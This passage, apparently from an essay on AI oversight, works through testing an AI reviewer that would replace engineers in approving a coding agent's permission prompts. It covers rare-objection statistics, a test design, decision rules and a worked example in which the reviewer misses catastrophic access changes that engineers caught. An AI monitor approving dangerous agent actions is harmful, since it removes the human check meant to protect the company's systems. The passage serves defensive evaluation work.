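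Rare objections are a harder problem than averages. If 1 percent of people object, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no objector is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

If the simulation has also erased the objection, the corrected estimate is zero and the data contain no sign of an error. If 1 percent of people object, a developer needs 299 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one objector, and about 2,500 to estimate that share with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

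Correcting the percentage also doesn't change the individual answers. A developer might learn that people would have stopped 1 percent of the actions, while the simulator stopped none, but still wouldn't know which ones to stop.

### A worked test for one approval system

Suppose a company wants an AI reviewer to replace its engineers in answering a coding agent's permission prompts. The company could test the reviewer on four sets of cases.

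| Cases | Number | Who judges them | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dangers | 300, each from a different incident | The AI reviewer and one engineer per case | Objections lost and gained |
| Safe twins of those dangers | 300 | The AI reviewer | False alarms on similar commands |
| Ordinary actions, chosen at random | 3,000 | The AI reviewer | Everyday false alarm rate |
| Contested actions | 60 | The AI reviewer and 30 people per case | Minority objections |

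Security staff who do not work on the reviewer write roughly 400 cases of possible danger, based on incidents and near misses. Five experts read each case with its full context and no time limit. If at least four would stop the action, the case counts as a clear danger. Cases that divide the experts can be added to the contested set. The people who tune the reviewer see none of these cases before the test.

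To keep danger rare, each engineer sees one dangerous command among about 50 ordinary prompts and gets no feedback. As in Anthropic's study, the dangerous command never runs. At ten seconds per prompt, the 300 sessions take about 42 hours of the engineers' time.

The company's raters for the contested set include people the actions would affect, such as employees whose personal files the agent would open. With 30 raters, an objection that 10 percent of people share has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once. The AI reviewer estimates the share of people who would object to each action, and the company counts how many of these actions would exceed its threshold for asking a person.

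The company fixes its decision rule before it sees the results:

1. The AI reviewer may block no more than 1 percent of ordinary actions and 5 percent of safe twins.
2. The dangers that only the AI reviewer stopped must add up to a larger loss than those that only the engineers stopped.
3. If an engineer stopped a catastrophic action that the AI reviewer allowed, a person must continue to approve that kind of action.
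4. If the AI reviewer would send fewer than nine in ten of the contested actions that drew objections to a person, people must continue to review those subjects.

Suppose the reviewer meets the first and fourth conditions and gets these results on the clear dangers:

| | AI reviewer objected | AI reviewer approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer objected | 205 | 4 | 209 |
| Engineer approved | 80 | 11 | 91 |
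| Total | 285 | 15 | 300 |

The AI reviewer stopped 95 percent of the dangers and the engineers 70 percent. But suppose a serious danger costs as much as 1,000 interruptions and a catastrophic one as much as 100,000. If three of the four lost objections and two of the 80 gained ones were catastrophic, the totals are:

lost: 3 × 100,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 301,000 interruptions

gained: 2 × 100,000 + 78 × 1,000 = 278,000 interruptions

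The AI reviewer fails the second condition, although it stopped 76 more dangers than the engineers did. (This calculation assumes that each kind of danger is as common at work as in the test. If not, the company should weight each case by how often its kind occurs.)

If all three catastrophic cases were changes to who can access the company's systems, the company could keep requiring an engineer's approval for such changes, in addition to the AI review. That should leave one lost objection against 80 gained. Because the company chose this remedy after seeing the results, it must test it on new cases. If 60 new access changes produce no lost objections, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 percent on the rate of lost objections for such changes.

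Checking actions at random after the launch would reveal few missed dangers. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI reviewer misses 5 percent of those, it approves one dangerous action in every 20,000. A person who checked 1,000 approved actions a month would find a dangerous one about every 20 months. The company would learn of missed dangers sooner if it made it easy for employees to report damage and near misses. It could then turn each report into a new test case.
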